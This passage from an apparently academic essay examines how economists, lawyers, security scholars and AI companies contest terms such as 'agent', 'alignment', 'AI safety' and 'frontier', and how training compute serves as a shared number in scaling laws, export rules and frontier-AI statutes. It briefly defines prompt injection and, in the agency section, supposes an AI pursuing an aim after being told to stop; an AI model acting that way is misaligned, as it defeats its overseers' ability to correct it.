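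Kasirzadeh and Gabriel analyze the word more systematically. They collected seven definitions of an AI agent from computer science, published between 1995 and 2024, and drew four dimensions from them. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy is the power to affect an environment, and it counts for more in a physical environment than in a simulated one. Goal complexity runs from a single direct aim to goals the system must break into many parts and balance. Generality is the range of tasks the system can handle. Each dimension has levels from 0 to 5, and they rated four systems as examples.

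| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, an early chatbot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, a 2024 model | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| A Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The two language models are now old, but the table still shows why a single scale of agency causes trouble. The car scores higher than Claude on autonomy and efficacy, and lower on generality, so we can't say which is more of an agent without choosing a dimension. A road-safety official would care about efficacy, and an economist estimating how many jobs a system might affect would care about generality. The ratings also apply only to a system in a particular setting, because new tools can change a model's efficacy without changing the model.

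The scheme does not cover the security scholar's meaning. None of its four dimensions records whose goals the system serves, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say their account does not require an agent to have mental states like a human's. Two people could therefore agree on all four ratings and still disagree about intent. They can restate the dispute and test it if "intent" means a pattern of behaviour, such as pursuing an aim after being told to stop. If it means that the system consciously wants something, the question about the mouse arises again.

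### Three ways the method could mislead

The first two steps assume that people know which word to bar, but they may not. *Merely verbal disputes and common ground* (Miller, 2022) describes a conversation in a Dublin pub in 2016, where people at a long table had split into two groups, both talking about American politics. Aidan, at one end, said that Bernie Sanders had won the election with 79.6% of the vote. Evan, at the other end, corrected the figure to 69.8%. Both figures were right, because Aidan was talking about the primary in Alaska and Evan about the one in Hawaii.

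Miller objects that Chalmers makes verbal disputes depend on context without explaining how to work out what the context is. To address this, Miller uses the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's idea of common ground, which is whatever everyone in a conversation accepts for its purposes, believes that the others accept, and so on. For Miller, a dispute is merely verbal if what both people are saying already belongs to their common ground, but a difference in how they use language keeps them from realising it.

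This warning is useful for AI because unstated details cause many of the mismatches. Two evaluators may report different scores for what sounds like the same model because they tested different versions or gave it different tools. They can avoid the problem by recording the version, date, tools and number of attempts before they look for a word to bar.

But Miller's condition is too demanding to replace Chalmers's method. If the economist has never seen the evaluator's test results, they are not common ground between the two, even though he would accept them at once. The condition does not even fit the pub example well. By Stalnaker's definition, Aidan and Evan would each have had to believe that the other accepted both figures, which is a lot to assume of two people who had been in separate conversations.

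The second worry is that some differences in meaning go too deep for barring a word to help. Cohnitz (2020) observes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that the right response to a merely verbal dispute is to declare it over. Mistaking a deeper disagreement for a verbal one would therefore end an argument that people needed to have.

Miranda Vilchis (2021), in *More than merely verbal disputes*, considers a hard case from physics in which two people say "gravity", but one means Newton's concept and the other Einstein's. Barring the word may not leave them with neutral terms, because "mass", "space" and "time" also mean different things in the two theories. This is another example of Kuhn's incommensurability. Chalmers concedes that he has no conclusive argument against the view that language is a web of linked terms, none more basic than the rest.

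But he does not need one to defend the method. The two people need only one sentence that both understand and disagree about, such as one about how far starlight bends when it passes close to the Sun. Einstein's theory implies that it bends by about 1.75 seconds of arc, and a calculation from Newton's gives half that. The two people can measure the bending with a telescope without agreeing on what gravity is, just as the physicists who disagreed about the electron's mass accepted the same measurements.

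Economists who disagree about AI are in a similar position. Acemoglu and Korinek have different ideas of what makes a task difficult. Although this could be called a deep conceptual disagreement, the wages of copywriters and nurses could still help decide between them. Deep disagreements are harder to resolve when the only sentence the parties dispute is about 2040. Even then, they can use the method to discover that they disagree, which a shared word might have hidden.

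The third problem is that a dispute about a word can be a real disagreement about what to value, as the philosophers David Plunkett and Timothy Sundell argue. People argue over whether waterboarding is torture even when they agree on exactly what the interrogators did. Plunkett and Sundell's *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013) calls such exchanges metalinguistic negotiations. The speakers seem to be describing an act, but each is arguing for a way of using the word, and the choice affects how people will treat the act. Their *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation* (2023) separates these from arguments about what a word in fact means, which a dictionary might settle.

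Suppose a regulator says a chatbot has a "dangerous capability" because it is very good at changing people's political opinions, and the company that makes it says this is just good writing. They may agree on how many opinions it changes, but the regulator wants the phrase to cover persuasion because the company would then have to add safeguards. Dismissing this as an argument about words would help the company, which would rather not discuss safeguards.

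Chalmers can accept most of this. He says that people have good reasons to argue about what a word *should* mean, and he treats the astronomers' quarrel over Pluto as one such argument. His method also helps make these arguments explicit. Once the phrase is barred, the regulator has to say something like "Companies should have to limit how far a chatbot can shift people's votes", and the company has to accept or reject that.

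Other philosophers doubt that negotiation over words explains disputes about values. Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, argues that such negotiation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. Rast, in *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement*, accepts that some value disputes are about words, but thinks Plunkett and Sundell get the order of justification backwards when they say that speakers negotiate a word's best use based on the role it already plays in society. Plunkett and Sundell rarely claim to have shown that a particular dispute is a negotiation over words, and aim only to make that reading plausible.

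In the chatbot case, the regulator and the company could find out by settling the safeguards first and then seeing whether they still care about the phrase. If they don't, their dispute over the phrase was about the safeguards. If the company still objects, it probably fears what customers and investors will think of a product with a "dangerous capability". The regulator may also have a reason to persist, because a law has to name what it covers, even if she can do without the phrase in a meeting.

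## Power: when one group sets the vocabulary

If the regulator gets her way and "dangerous capability" comes to cover persuasion, economists, journalists and rival companies will have to use the phrase as she does, whether or not they agree. The same will happen with the company's meaning if the company wins. Much of the language that different fields use to discuss the future of AI may have come about like this. On this view, economists, lawyers and security scholars took terms such as "AI safety", "alignment" and "frontier model" from AI companies and a small circle of researchers and donors, rather than arriving at them through trade. They did so because those groups controlled the models, much of the money and a good deal of the access to politicians. The fields' cooperation would then be an enforced trading zone, even if nobody ever gave an order.

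### Does trade need equals?

Galison considers the objection that "trade" suggests a voluntary deal between equals. He replies that unequal groups also change each other. Historians no longer describe empire as London reshaping Delhi and Paris reshaping Dakar while the imperial powers stayed the same. French impressionists learned from Japanese prints, for example, and jazz drew on the music of West Africa. Galison sees the radio engineers' influence on Schwinger the same way.

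Galison also suggests that unequal exchange follows a pattern that some linguists have proposed, in which the dominant group tends to supply a contact language's words and the subordinate group the rules for combining them. The radar pidgin fits, since it combined the physicists' words with the engineers' rules. But he warns that the pattern may not be universal. His own example of Police Motu fits it badly, because that language grew out of Motu while the colony's rulers spoke English.

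Galison accepts that a gap in power could in theory be too wide for his concept of a trading zone to apply. A laboratory might then resemble a colonial outpost that refuses all local materials, machinery and staff. He doubts that any gap is that complete, since even slaveholding societies changed under the influence of the people they enslaved.

According to *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects (cont'd.)*, Star and the information scholar Geoffrey Bowker took the stricter view that boundary objects exist only between relatively equal groups. The weights and measures that colonial governments imposed do not qualify, even though rulers and subjects both used them.

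Huvila (2011), in *The politics of boundary objects*, seems to take the opposite view. He studied archaeological reports, which pass between groups with conflicting interests. Excavation usually destroys the site, so anyone who wants to know what was there depends on what the archaeologists chose to write down. Huvila concludes that making or reshaping a boundary object is "always an attempt to make a hegemonic intervention". He takes the term hegemony from the political theorists Ernesto Laclau and Chantal Mouffe, who use it to mean roughly that one group's view comes to be taken as everyone's.

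Huvila concludes from one kind of document that shared terms are always attempts to gain authority, which is a strong claim for that evidence. But attempts can fail or meet rival attempts. At the Berkeley museum, Alexander, Grinnell and the university each tried to become indispensable to the others, and none fully succeeded. If Huvila is right, the useful question is whether anyone else was in a position to resist.

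*Boundary Objects in Information Science* (Huvila, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) reviews a study of national guidelines for clinical practice. The guidelines helped doctors and nurses work together, but writing them was also political, because each group tried to use them to promote its own concerns. Other researchers in the review found that people can steer a joint project by restricting the flow of information or by recognising some participants' expertise and not others', both of which AI companies can do.

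### How three terms spread

The idea behind "alignment" came from outside AI companies. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) traces it to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that if we cannot easily interfere with machines once they are running, we had better be sure that the purpose we give them is the one we really want. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) adds Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good as early sources, and credits Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom with giving the discussion momentum in this century. In 2014 Stuart Russell, a computer science professor at Berkeley, called for AI "provably aligned with human values", and Yudkowsky's small charity, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put "aligning" in the title of its research agenda.

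The companies adopted the word later, and its meaning has since widened. *You Are What You Eat* defines alignment as ensuring that an AI system is *trying* to do what a human wants. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) finds that some people call a system aligned if it reliably carries out the tasks its users set. That meaning suits a company with a product to sell, because making the product better at tasks then counts as work on the problem that worried Wiener. It is harder to establish whether companies caused the shift, since engineers who train a model to follow instructions may have stretched the word without thinking about sales.

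"AI safety" has a similar history, with more money behind it. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. Its members come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and from the study of threats to human survival. The paper examines four places where the community forms and passes on its ideas: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, takes a job at an AI company, spends her evenings on the community's forums, and brings its vocabulary to work without anyone coercing her.

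In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried gave large sums to these causes through his exchange's Future Fund. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the grants strengthened the community and its influence on how outsiders think about AI, and that policymakers in America and Europe soon turned to it for solutions. They make a good case that the community had the means to spread its terms, but they study the community rather than the officials it may have influenced. An official who borrowed its language might have done so for the money, for lack of an alternative, or because the arguments convinced him.

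The word "frontier" spread fastest. In July 2023 *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) used "frontier AI" for highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Several of its authors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and others were academics, including the economist Korinek. That month the White House used the word in a document on AI companies' voluntary commitments, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. In September the British government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. Stanford University researchers had coined "foundation model" in 2021, so the government replaced a university's term with one that the largest companies had adopted two months earlier. By November "frontier AI" was the central category of Britain's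 AI Safety Summit, according to *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review by the legal research institute LawAI.

People outside the companies sometimes chose the word "frontier" aware of its associations. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, advises readers who talk to policymakers. It reports that "frontier" is well received in Washington, where it recalls John F. Kennedy's "New Frontier" and a bill called the Endless Frontier Act. It also warns that industry has converged on the term, so using it may make a speaker seem sympathetic to industry. The post describes "superintelligence" as sounding like science fiction and "transformative AI" as jargon. This is out-talk in Galison's sense, except that the speaker chooses words to win the listener's support as well as to be understood.

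Companies have also had an early advantage in legislatures. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed a US Senate subcommittee's hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. She found that participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry and used stories about AI's past and future to argue for some forms of regulation and dismiss others. Critics of the companies also testified, including Russell and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who appeared beside Anthropic's chief executive in July 2023.

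### What researchers mean by "AI safety"

If the strongest group sets the vocabulary, the effects should appear in what a word leaves out. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, look for such effects using the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between a group's manifest concept, which its members believe they are applying, and its operative concept, which actually determines how they apply the word.

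Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that, under the manifest concept of AI safety, a research project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. By that definition, work on biased algorithms, misinformation and privacy is safety research. In practice, they argue, people in the field often treat such work as marginal because they use "safety" to mean preventing catastrophes caused by future systems. Wikipedia's entry on AI safety begins with the broad definition, then adds that the field is particularly concerned with threats to human existence. The main reason given for the AI Alignment Forum, a website for safety researchers, is that powerful misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has faced. A second concept used in practice treats safety as a branch of engineering, which excludes philosophical arguments about advanced AI and many proposals for regulating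 it.

The boundary matters because it affects who gets funding, who counts as an expert and whom politicians invite. Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend the broad definition, partly because it would bring researchers who study discrimination into political discussions of AI safety. Even the broad definition leaves out questions about who holds power over AI and whether they hold it legitimately, since these are not only about harm. The people who most want to ask who chose the vocabulary might therefore still be outside the field.

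Their evidence is a set of quotations, and they didn't count how often researchers use each concept. Their own survey of the field points partly the other way, since it describes much technical work on hateful text, leaked personal data and other present harms. Counting which papers researchers submit to safety workshops, and which the organisers accept, would be a better test.

The narrow meaning of "safety" now appears in law. According to the Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, statutes on frontier AI define catastrophic risk as mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. The EU's code of practice limits systemic risk to four kinds: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. Other laws, such as Colorado's statute on automated decisions, deal with discrimination. The think tank defends this division,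 arguing that some harms depend on how developers build a model and others on how people use it. That argument is reasonable, and the law still covers harms outside the narrow sense of "safety". But researchers who study discrimination may get less money and attention if both go to work labelled "safety".

### Dependence on the companies' models

A group can refuse a word more easily if it doesn't depend on the people who use it. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, less than ten years ago a university could afford to train a language model, because training took only a handful of specialised chips. Companies produced about 60% of notable AI models in 2023 and nearly 90% in 2024, according to Stanford's AI Index. Outside researchers who want to study the strongest systems must usually rent them on the companies' terms, without seeing the training data.

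Companies also write most of the documents that describe these systems. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) examines their voluntary safety policies, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It credits the companies with investing more in safety than any law required, and with delaying or restricting some releases because of their own tests. But the companies define the risks, choose the tests and interpret the results. Outsiders depend on these documents much as Huvila's readers depend on the archaeologist's report. New statutes have begun to define some of the risks, but regulators still rely heavily on the companies' measurements.

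*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) gives an example of what the companies' account can leave out. Drawing on the journalist Karen Hao's reporting about OpenAI, it argues that executives spoke of safety mainly in terms of catastrophe, which drew attention away from nearer problems such as job losses. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, quoted in Hendrix's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), go further. They think the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publications. This would be hard to confirm, because it concerns papers that nobody wrote or that reviewers rejected.

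### Borrowing from economics and security studies

The companies and the researchers close to them have also taken a good deal from other fields, including part of the theory of alignment from economics. *Positive AI* (2023) points out that economists and lawyers had already studied how to get an agent to pursue a principal's goals. They know, for example, that no contract can cover every situation, and that paying people for what is easy to measure makes them neglect the rest. A designer who rewards an AI for a measurable score faces the same difficulty.

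They also supplied a rule for turning savings on single tasks into a forecast for a whole economy. According to a theorem by the economist Charles Hulten, the productivity gain is roughly the affected tasks' share of output multiplied by the average cut in their cost. Acemoglu applied this rule with the affected tasks at about 4.6% of output and an average saving of a little over 15%, which gave his forecast of a 0.71% gain over ten years.

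In November 2025 Anthropic applied the same theorem in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*. Its researchers had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. They concluded that existing models could add 1.8 percentage points to annual growth in American labour productivity for a decade. Labour productivity is a different measure from Acemoglu's, but most of the gap comes from the inputs, so readers can see that the two sides disagree about how many tasks AI will affect and how much time it will save. The theorem is an approximation for small changes, so neither figure is good evidence about a much larger transformation.

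The economists supplied the rule, as Galison's pattern would suggest. The pattern would also have Anthropic supply the words, but many of them came from the government catalogue of occupations that the company used to sort the tasks. Anthropic contributed the measurements, which it took from private conversations and judged with its own model. Outsiders can recalculate the result with other figures, but they can't easily check Anthropic's.

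AI researchers borrowed both the term "threat model" and the rule for writing one from computer security. They write a threat model when they test whether an AI model resists attack. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe it as a statement of the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A computer security specialist could read one and object that a real attacker would know more.

Borrowing from nuclear strategy has worked less well. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, organise policy around deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. None of the three had made a career in nuclear strategy. They describe a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that tries to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the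 project by cyberattack or, in the extreme, by bombing data centres.

The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but the rules are different. Under nuclear deterrence, a state holds back because its victim would retaliate. Under the new version, a rival strikes before the project succeeds, and has to judge from outside how close the project is. Rendall and colleagues warn that assessments of AI capabilities are often wrong, and such errors are therefore a more serious problem for this scheme than for the old one. "Nonproliferation" carries over better to advanced chips, which are scarce and hard to make, as enriched uranium is, but badly to a model's weights, which a thief can copy at almost no cost.

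Sometimes a group borrows another field's vocabulary without anyone from that field taking part. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* discusses Microsoft's explanation of why its Bing chatbot behaved strangely in 2023. The company's blog said long conversations could leave the model "confused", a word for a disoriented person, although the change was in the statistical distribution of its outputs. The paper argues that such words affect which remedies people notice. It is a conceptual analysis, so it does not show that a different word would have led Microsoft's engineers to choose another remedy.

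AI companies have freely borrowed words from weaker fields, so these cases don't support a general rule that stronger groups supply the words and weaker groups supply the rules. A borrowed rule seems to survive better when someone trained in the field it came from applies it, as Anthropic's economists did, and when others in that field can catch mistakes.

### Who gets to name things

Defenders of the companies can reply that a laboratory training the largest models will be the first to notice some new behaviours and has to call them something. Others then use the same names because they are convenient.

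This explains some terms well, but it doesn't explain "frontier", a category whose boundary someone has to choose. *Frontier AI Regulation* reports that its writers could not agree on that boundary. Some of them preferred to define frontier development by its aim of producing new and broad capabilities, and the paper asked readers for comments. Outsiders can also see things first. In 2022 the independent programmer Simon Willison coined "prompt injection" for attacks that hide instructions in the text a model reads, and AI companies now use the term.

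Outsiders have also changed the terms. The EU's lawmakers built their rules around "general-purpose AI", and Anderljung and colleagues avoided that phrase to prevent confusion with its legal meaning. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

When a word is written into law, the people who coined it can lose control of its meaning. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that rules for the most advanced models will usually need to define those models, and that the definition might refer to technical inputs, capabilities or how people will use the model. LawAI's review of concepts adds that many courts read undefined terms in their ordinary sense, even if experts use them differently. Lawyers can also exploit a badly chosen word. The Outer Space Treaty banned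 placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", and the Soviet Union developed a nuclear weapon that travelled through space without technically completing an orbit.

Most of these changes came from governments, which can pass laws and fine companies. The changes are good evidence that AI companies don't control the vocabulary alone, but weaker evidence that economists or discrimination researchers can change it. The British decision narrowed the institute's work in the way that Harding and Kirk-Giannini regret.

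### Telling imposed words from adopted ones

An imposed word and an adopted one can look the same in print, so researchers need to look at how people behave when the pressure to use it changes. When Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed in November 2022, the Future Fund closed, but Ahmed and colleagues report that the AI safety community was still going strong. This suggests that its language didn't depend on that one donor. Other donors remained, however, so comparing researchers who lost all their funding with those who kept theirs would be a better test.

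Researchers could also compare what the same people write for different readers. If economists use "frontier model" when they apply for company data but "large language model" in their own journals, they are probably adopting the company's term to get the data. If they use "frontier model" in both, they may find it useful. Huvila and colleagues mention a helpful distinction by Natalia Levina and Emmanuelle Vaast between objects that managers designate as bridges between groups and objects that people actually use as bridges. A term that appears in every joint statement but that nobody uses in calculations belongs to the first kind.

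The two sides' definitions are also evidence of whether the exchange between them is a trade. LawAI's review collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, and a historian could date them and trace who changed a definition after whose objection. If companies revise their definitions after economists or ethicists object, as well as the other way round, the exchange is a trade, however unequal. The review also cites a study by Peter Krafft and colleagues, who found that AI researchers tended to define AI by its technical functions and policymakers by its resemblance to human performance. Policymakers had evidently not just copied the researchers, but they may have copied companies' advertising. Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI* criticizes companies for routinely describing their products in human terms and the media for letting them.

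The most direct test of this power is to ask what happens to people who refuse the group's terms. An economist who prefers another word to "frontier" may only have to explain her choice to a referee. A small company that rejects the EU's category of general-purpose AI still has to obey the law. If a researcher needs access to an unreleased model, the developer's definition of a dangerous capability may determine which experiments she can run, whatever terms she uses in her paper.

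## Training compute: can one number serve engineers, economists and regulators?

A company has less room to reinterpret a count of arithmetic operations than a phrase such as "dangerous capability". If it reports 3 × 10^25 FLOP for a model, and an outsider who knows its chips and training schedule calculates 3 × 10^26, one of them has made a mistake. Training compute could therefore give the fields that forecast AI a shared number to check, as the count of curves did for physicists and geometers. Lawmakers in the European Union and three American states have already based legal duties on it.

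### How to count the operations

Many developers keep the number secret, so outsiders estimate it. *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, describes two ways to do this. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips, their peak speed, the training time, and the utilisation rate, which is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Chips fall short of their peak mostly because they wait for data from memory and from one another.

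Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 40% utilisation:

10,000 × 10^15 × 7.8 × 10^6 × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP

Outsiders usually have to guess the utilisation rate. Sevilla and colleagues were also unsure of it, but recommended assuming 30% for large language models and 40% for other models. At 30%, the same cluster would perform 2.3 × 10^25 floating-point operations.

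The other method starts from the model and its training data. Sevilla and colleagues calculate training compute as 2 × connections × 3 × training examples × passes through the data. The 2 counts the multiplication and the addition that each connection needs. The 3 covers running the model forwards and then working backwards to adjust the weights, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward run. For a language model trained with one pass through its data, the total is roughly six operations per weight per token, where a token is a word or part of a word.

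Meta's Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, can be used to check one method against the other. It has 405 billion weights and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the operation count is 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13, or 3.8 × 10^25. Meta also reported about 31 million chip-hours on chips with a peak speed just under 10^15 operations per second. At full speed, the chips would have performed 1.1 × 10^26 operations in that time, so they ran at about 35% of their peak, between the two recommended rates.

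The method based on the model is easy to misuse. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. With the smaller figure and its 14.8 trillion training tokens, the count is 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Using the larger figure would give 6 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high and would wrongly put the model above the European legal threshold.

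### Scaling laws and production functions

Engineers use training compute to predict how good a model will be before they pay for it. The formulas they use are called scaling laws, and *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* lists their three main variables: the number of weights, the amount of data and the compute for the final training run. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted one such law for the company DeepMind:

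loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. Since compute is about 6 × N × D, an engineer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a bigger model and more data. If she chooses the best split at each budget, ten times as much compute cuts the rest of the loss by about 30%.

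Developers waste compute when they split it badly between model size and training data. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while its Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion. Each took between 5 and 6 × 10^23 operations, but Chinchilla scored more than seven percentage points higher on a broad exam. Engineers therefore treat compute as one input among several. A regulator who had only the compute totals could not have told the two models apart.

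For economists, compute is something a firm buys. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, added up hardware, energy and staff, and found that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016. For growth, what matters is whether firms can replace compute with researchers, or with AI systems that do research. Economists often describe this with a production function in which K is compute, L is research labour, human or AI, and ρ sets how easily one replaces the other:

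research output = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), is above one when research labour and chips can easily replace each other, and below one when each is needed to make use of the other. Suppose AI systems multiply research labour by 100 while the supply of chips stays the same. With an elasticity of 2, output rises about thirtyfold. With an elasticity of 0.5, it never quite doubles, however much labour the firm adds, because the researchers have to wait for chips.

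Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In their baseline version, compute and labour were substitutes. When they allowed for the growing size of the experiments that frontier research requires, the two were complements. Eleven years of data from four companies are not enough to decide between these versions, and long-run growth forecasts depend heavily on which is right.

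Their K also differs from the engineers' number because it includes the experiments a company runs to test ideas, whereas Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* defines training compute as the operations needed for the final version of a system. An economist who used published training totals as K would leave out every failed run.

### Chips as a strategic good

Security scholars care more about who can get the chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that governments can control compute more easily than data or algorithms because large clusters are hard to hide, sellers can refuse buyers, officials can count chips, and only a few companies make the best ones.

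The American export rules of October 2023 used total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Chips that scored 4,800 or more needed a licence for sale to China. If the chips in the worked example use 16-bit arithmetic, each scores 1,000 × 16, or 16,000. A buyer limited to chips scoring just under 4,800 would need more than three times as many to match them, and would lose time as the extra chips exchanged data.

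The rule therefore measures a chip's speed, not the total compute used to train a model. Washington has tried to combine the two measures. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, before companies had to comply. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, which scores well over three times 4,800, to approved customers in China. The government had changed its mind about what rivals could do with such a chip, although the engineering measure was the same.

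### Thresholds in law

Under the EU's AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it took more than 10^25 operations to train. The European Commission (2025) says in its guidelines for developers that it may also designate other models as posing this risk. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a developer must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of learning that its model will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception.

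The European Commission uses a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, to help decide whether a model that can generate language, or turn text into images or video, counts as general-purpose. *EU Commission* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, notes that an earlier draft of the Commission's guidelines used 10^22. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

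The three American laws share a threshold ten times higher. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", so a company can't avoid the definition by switching to integer arithmetic. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same definition.

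| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue test | What counts towards the total | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25, as a presumption | None | Training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Over $500 million a year for the heavier duties | The original run and later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning | Since January 2026 |
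| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Same | Same | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Same | Same | Registration from January 2027, safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |

The revenue test separates "large" frontier developers from the rest. Any company that trains a frontier model must publish basic facts about it and report critical safety incidents. Only large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarise their assessments of that risk. In Illinois they will also have to pay for an independent audit every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes this requirement as a first among the states. Companies that only build applications on other developers' models fall outside New York's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

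Revenue measures how much regulation a company can afford, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous the company's model is. A start-up with rich investors and no customers could train a model with 10^27 operations and not be required to have a safety framework. The revenue threshold was also partly a result of bargaining. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, lawmakers raised it from $100 million to $500 million as one of several changes to address opponents' objections.

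An earlier California bill, SB 1047 of 2024, also used the cost of compute. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at cloud prices, according to another California State Assembly analysis. At 40% utilisation, the chips in the worked example would need about 69 million chip-hours to perform 10^26 operations. That would cost $139 million at $2 per chip-hour but $97 million at $1.40, so a fall in rental prices would have taken the same model out of the law's scope. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, arguing among other things that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold.

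The first version of New York's RAISE Act also set its threshold in money, applying to companies that had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models, according to JD Supra, a publisher of legal commentary. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that legislators then replaced this test with California's revenue figure.

### When one company modifies another's model

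Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The law firm Freshfields adds that a company that doesn't know the original figure, and can't estimate it, must use a third of the legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations.

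Suppose a company takes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and uses another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and software rewards its successes. The addition is 22% of the original, so in Europe the original developer remains responsible. But if that developer has kept its total secret and the company can't work it out, the addition is instead compared with 3.3 × 10^24, which it exceeds, so the company becomes responsible for the same model.

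Under California's law the two amounts count together, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26, so the resulting model is a frontier model. It is less clear whether the company is a frontier developer, because that definition also depends on the computing power "the person has used, or intends to use", and this company used only 2 × 10^25 of its own. Illinois's definition leaves out that phrase.

Such cases were rare when the EU drafted its rule. Pinsent Masons reported in 2025 that the AI Office knew of no existing modification large enough to bring a company under the systemic-risk duties.

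### Does the number still track danger?

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who then led a research group at the company Cohere, argued that compute thresholds are shortsighted because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Three developments support her argument.

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that this amount had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, in a little over two years, 10^25 operations could train a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 today. A fixed compute threshold would then miss models as capable as those it once covered.

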